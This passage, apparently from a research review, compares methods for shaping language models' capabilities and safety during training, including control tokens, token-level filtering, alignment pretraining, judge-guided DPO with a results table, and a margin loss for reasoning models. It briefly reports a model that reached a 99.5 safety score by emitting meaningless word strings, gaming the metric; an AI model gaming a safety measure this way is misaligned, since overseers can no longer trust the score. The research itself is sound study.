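Labels of this kind leave the unwanted ability in the model. Wang and colleagues object that anyone with access to an open model's parameters can manipulate the control signal. The objection would also apply to L_d, which raises p(x|bad) too. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed the unwanted tokens from the training signal, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold cut in computing power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed only the mix of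 documents. Adding more texts about well-behaved AI systems to the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models lowered a misalignment score from 45% to 9%.

Contrastive training has been used in pretraining, but the contrast is between texts. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model on web documents that included unsafe content. A judge model compared possible continuations of each passage, such as a safe rewrite of the original and the model's own attempt. One version was trained only on the likelihood of the better continuation, and another was trained with DPO on the better and the worse one. Quality in the table is the percentage of comparisons the trained model won against the starting model.

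| Training | Quality, ordinary openings | Quality, unsafe openings | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 76.9 |
| Likelihood of the original text | 54.5 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| Likelihood of the better of two continuations | 49.0 | 51.8 | 85.0 |
| DPO on a rewrite and one attempt | 60.2 | 87.2 | 81.9 |
| DPO on the original and 16 attempts | 73.6 | 77.7 | 91.1 |

The third and fourth rows use the same kinds of candidates, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the contrast. The contrast greatly improved the writing but made the model slightly less safe. Safety exceeded the likelihood-only result when the judge could choose among 16 attempts, but this makes training much slower. A safety score alone can be misleading, since a model trained on its own single attempts with no judge scored 99.5 by writing meaningless strings of words. The method has no labels,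 so a user cannot switch the behavior off. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues suggest control tokens for cases such as a film script that needs a villain.

Outside pretraining, there is a recent case in which plain conditional training was not enough. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) describes a model that receives a question and its answer and has to write the reasoning between them. Trained on likelihood alone, the model tended to ignore the answer and sometimes wrote reasoning that led to a wrong one. The likely cause is that the reasoning is far longer than the answer, so the answer accounts for little of the loss. The remedy was a margin loss on the average log-probability per token:

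L = L_LM + λ max(0, m − ℓ⁺ + ℓ⁻)

Here ℓ⁺ is the average for reasoning that reaches the right answer, ℓ⁻ is the average for reasoning that reaches a wrong one, and m is the required gap. This is also a contrast between texts, but the unwanted texts would suit a different answer. Korbak and colleagues' control tokens had a large advantage, since each one came directly before the single sentence it described.
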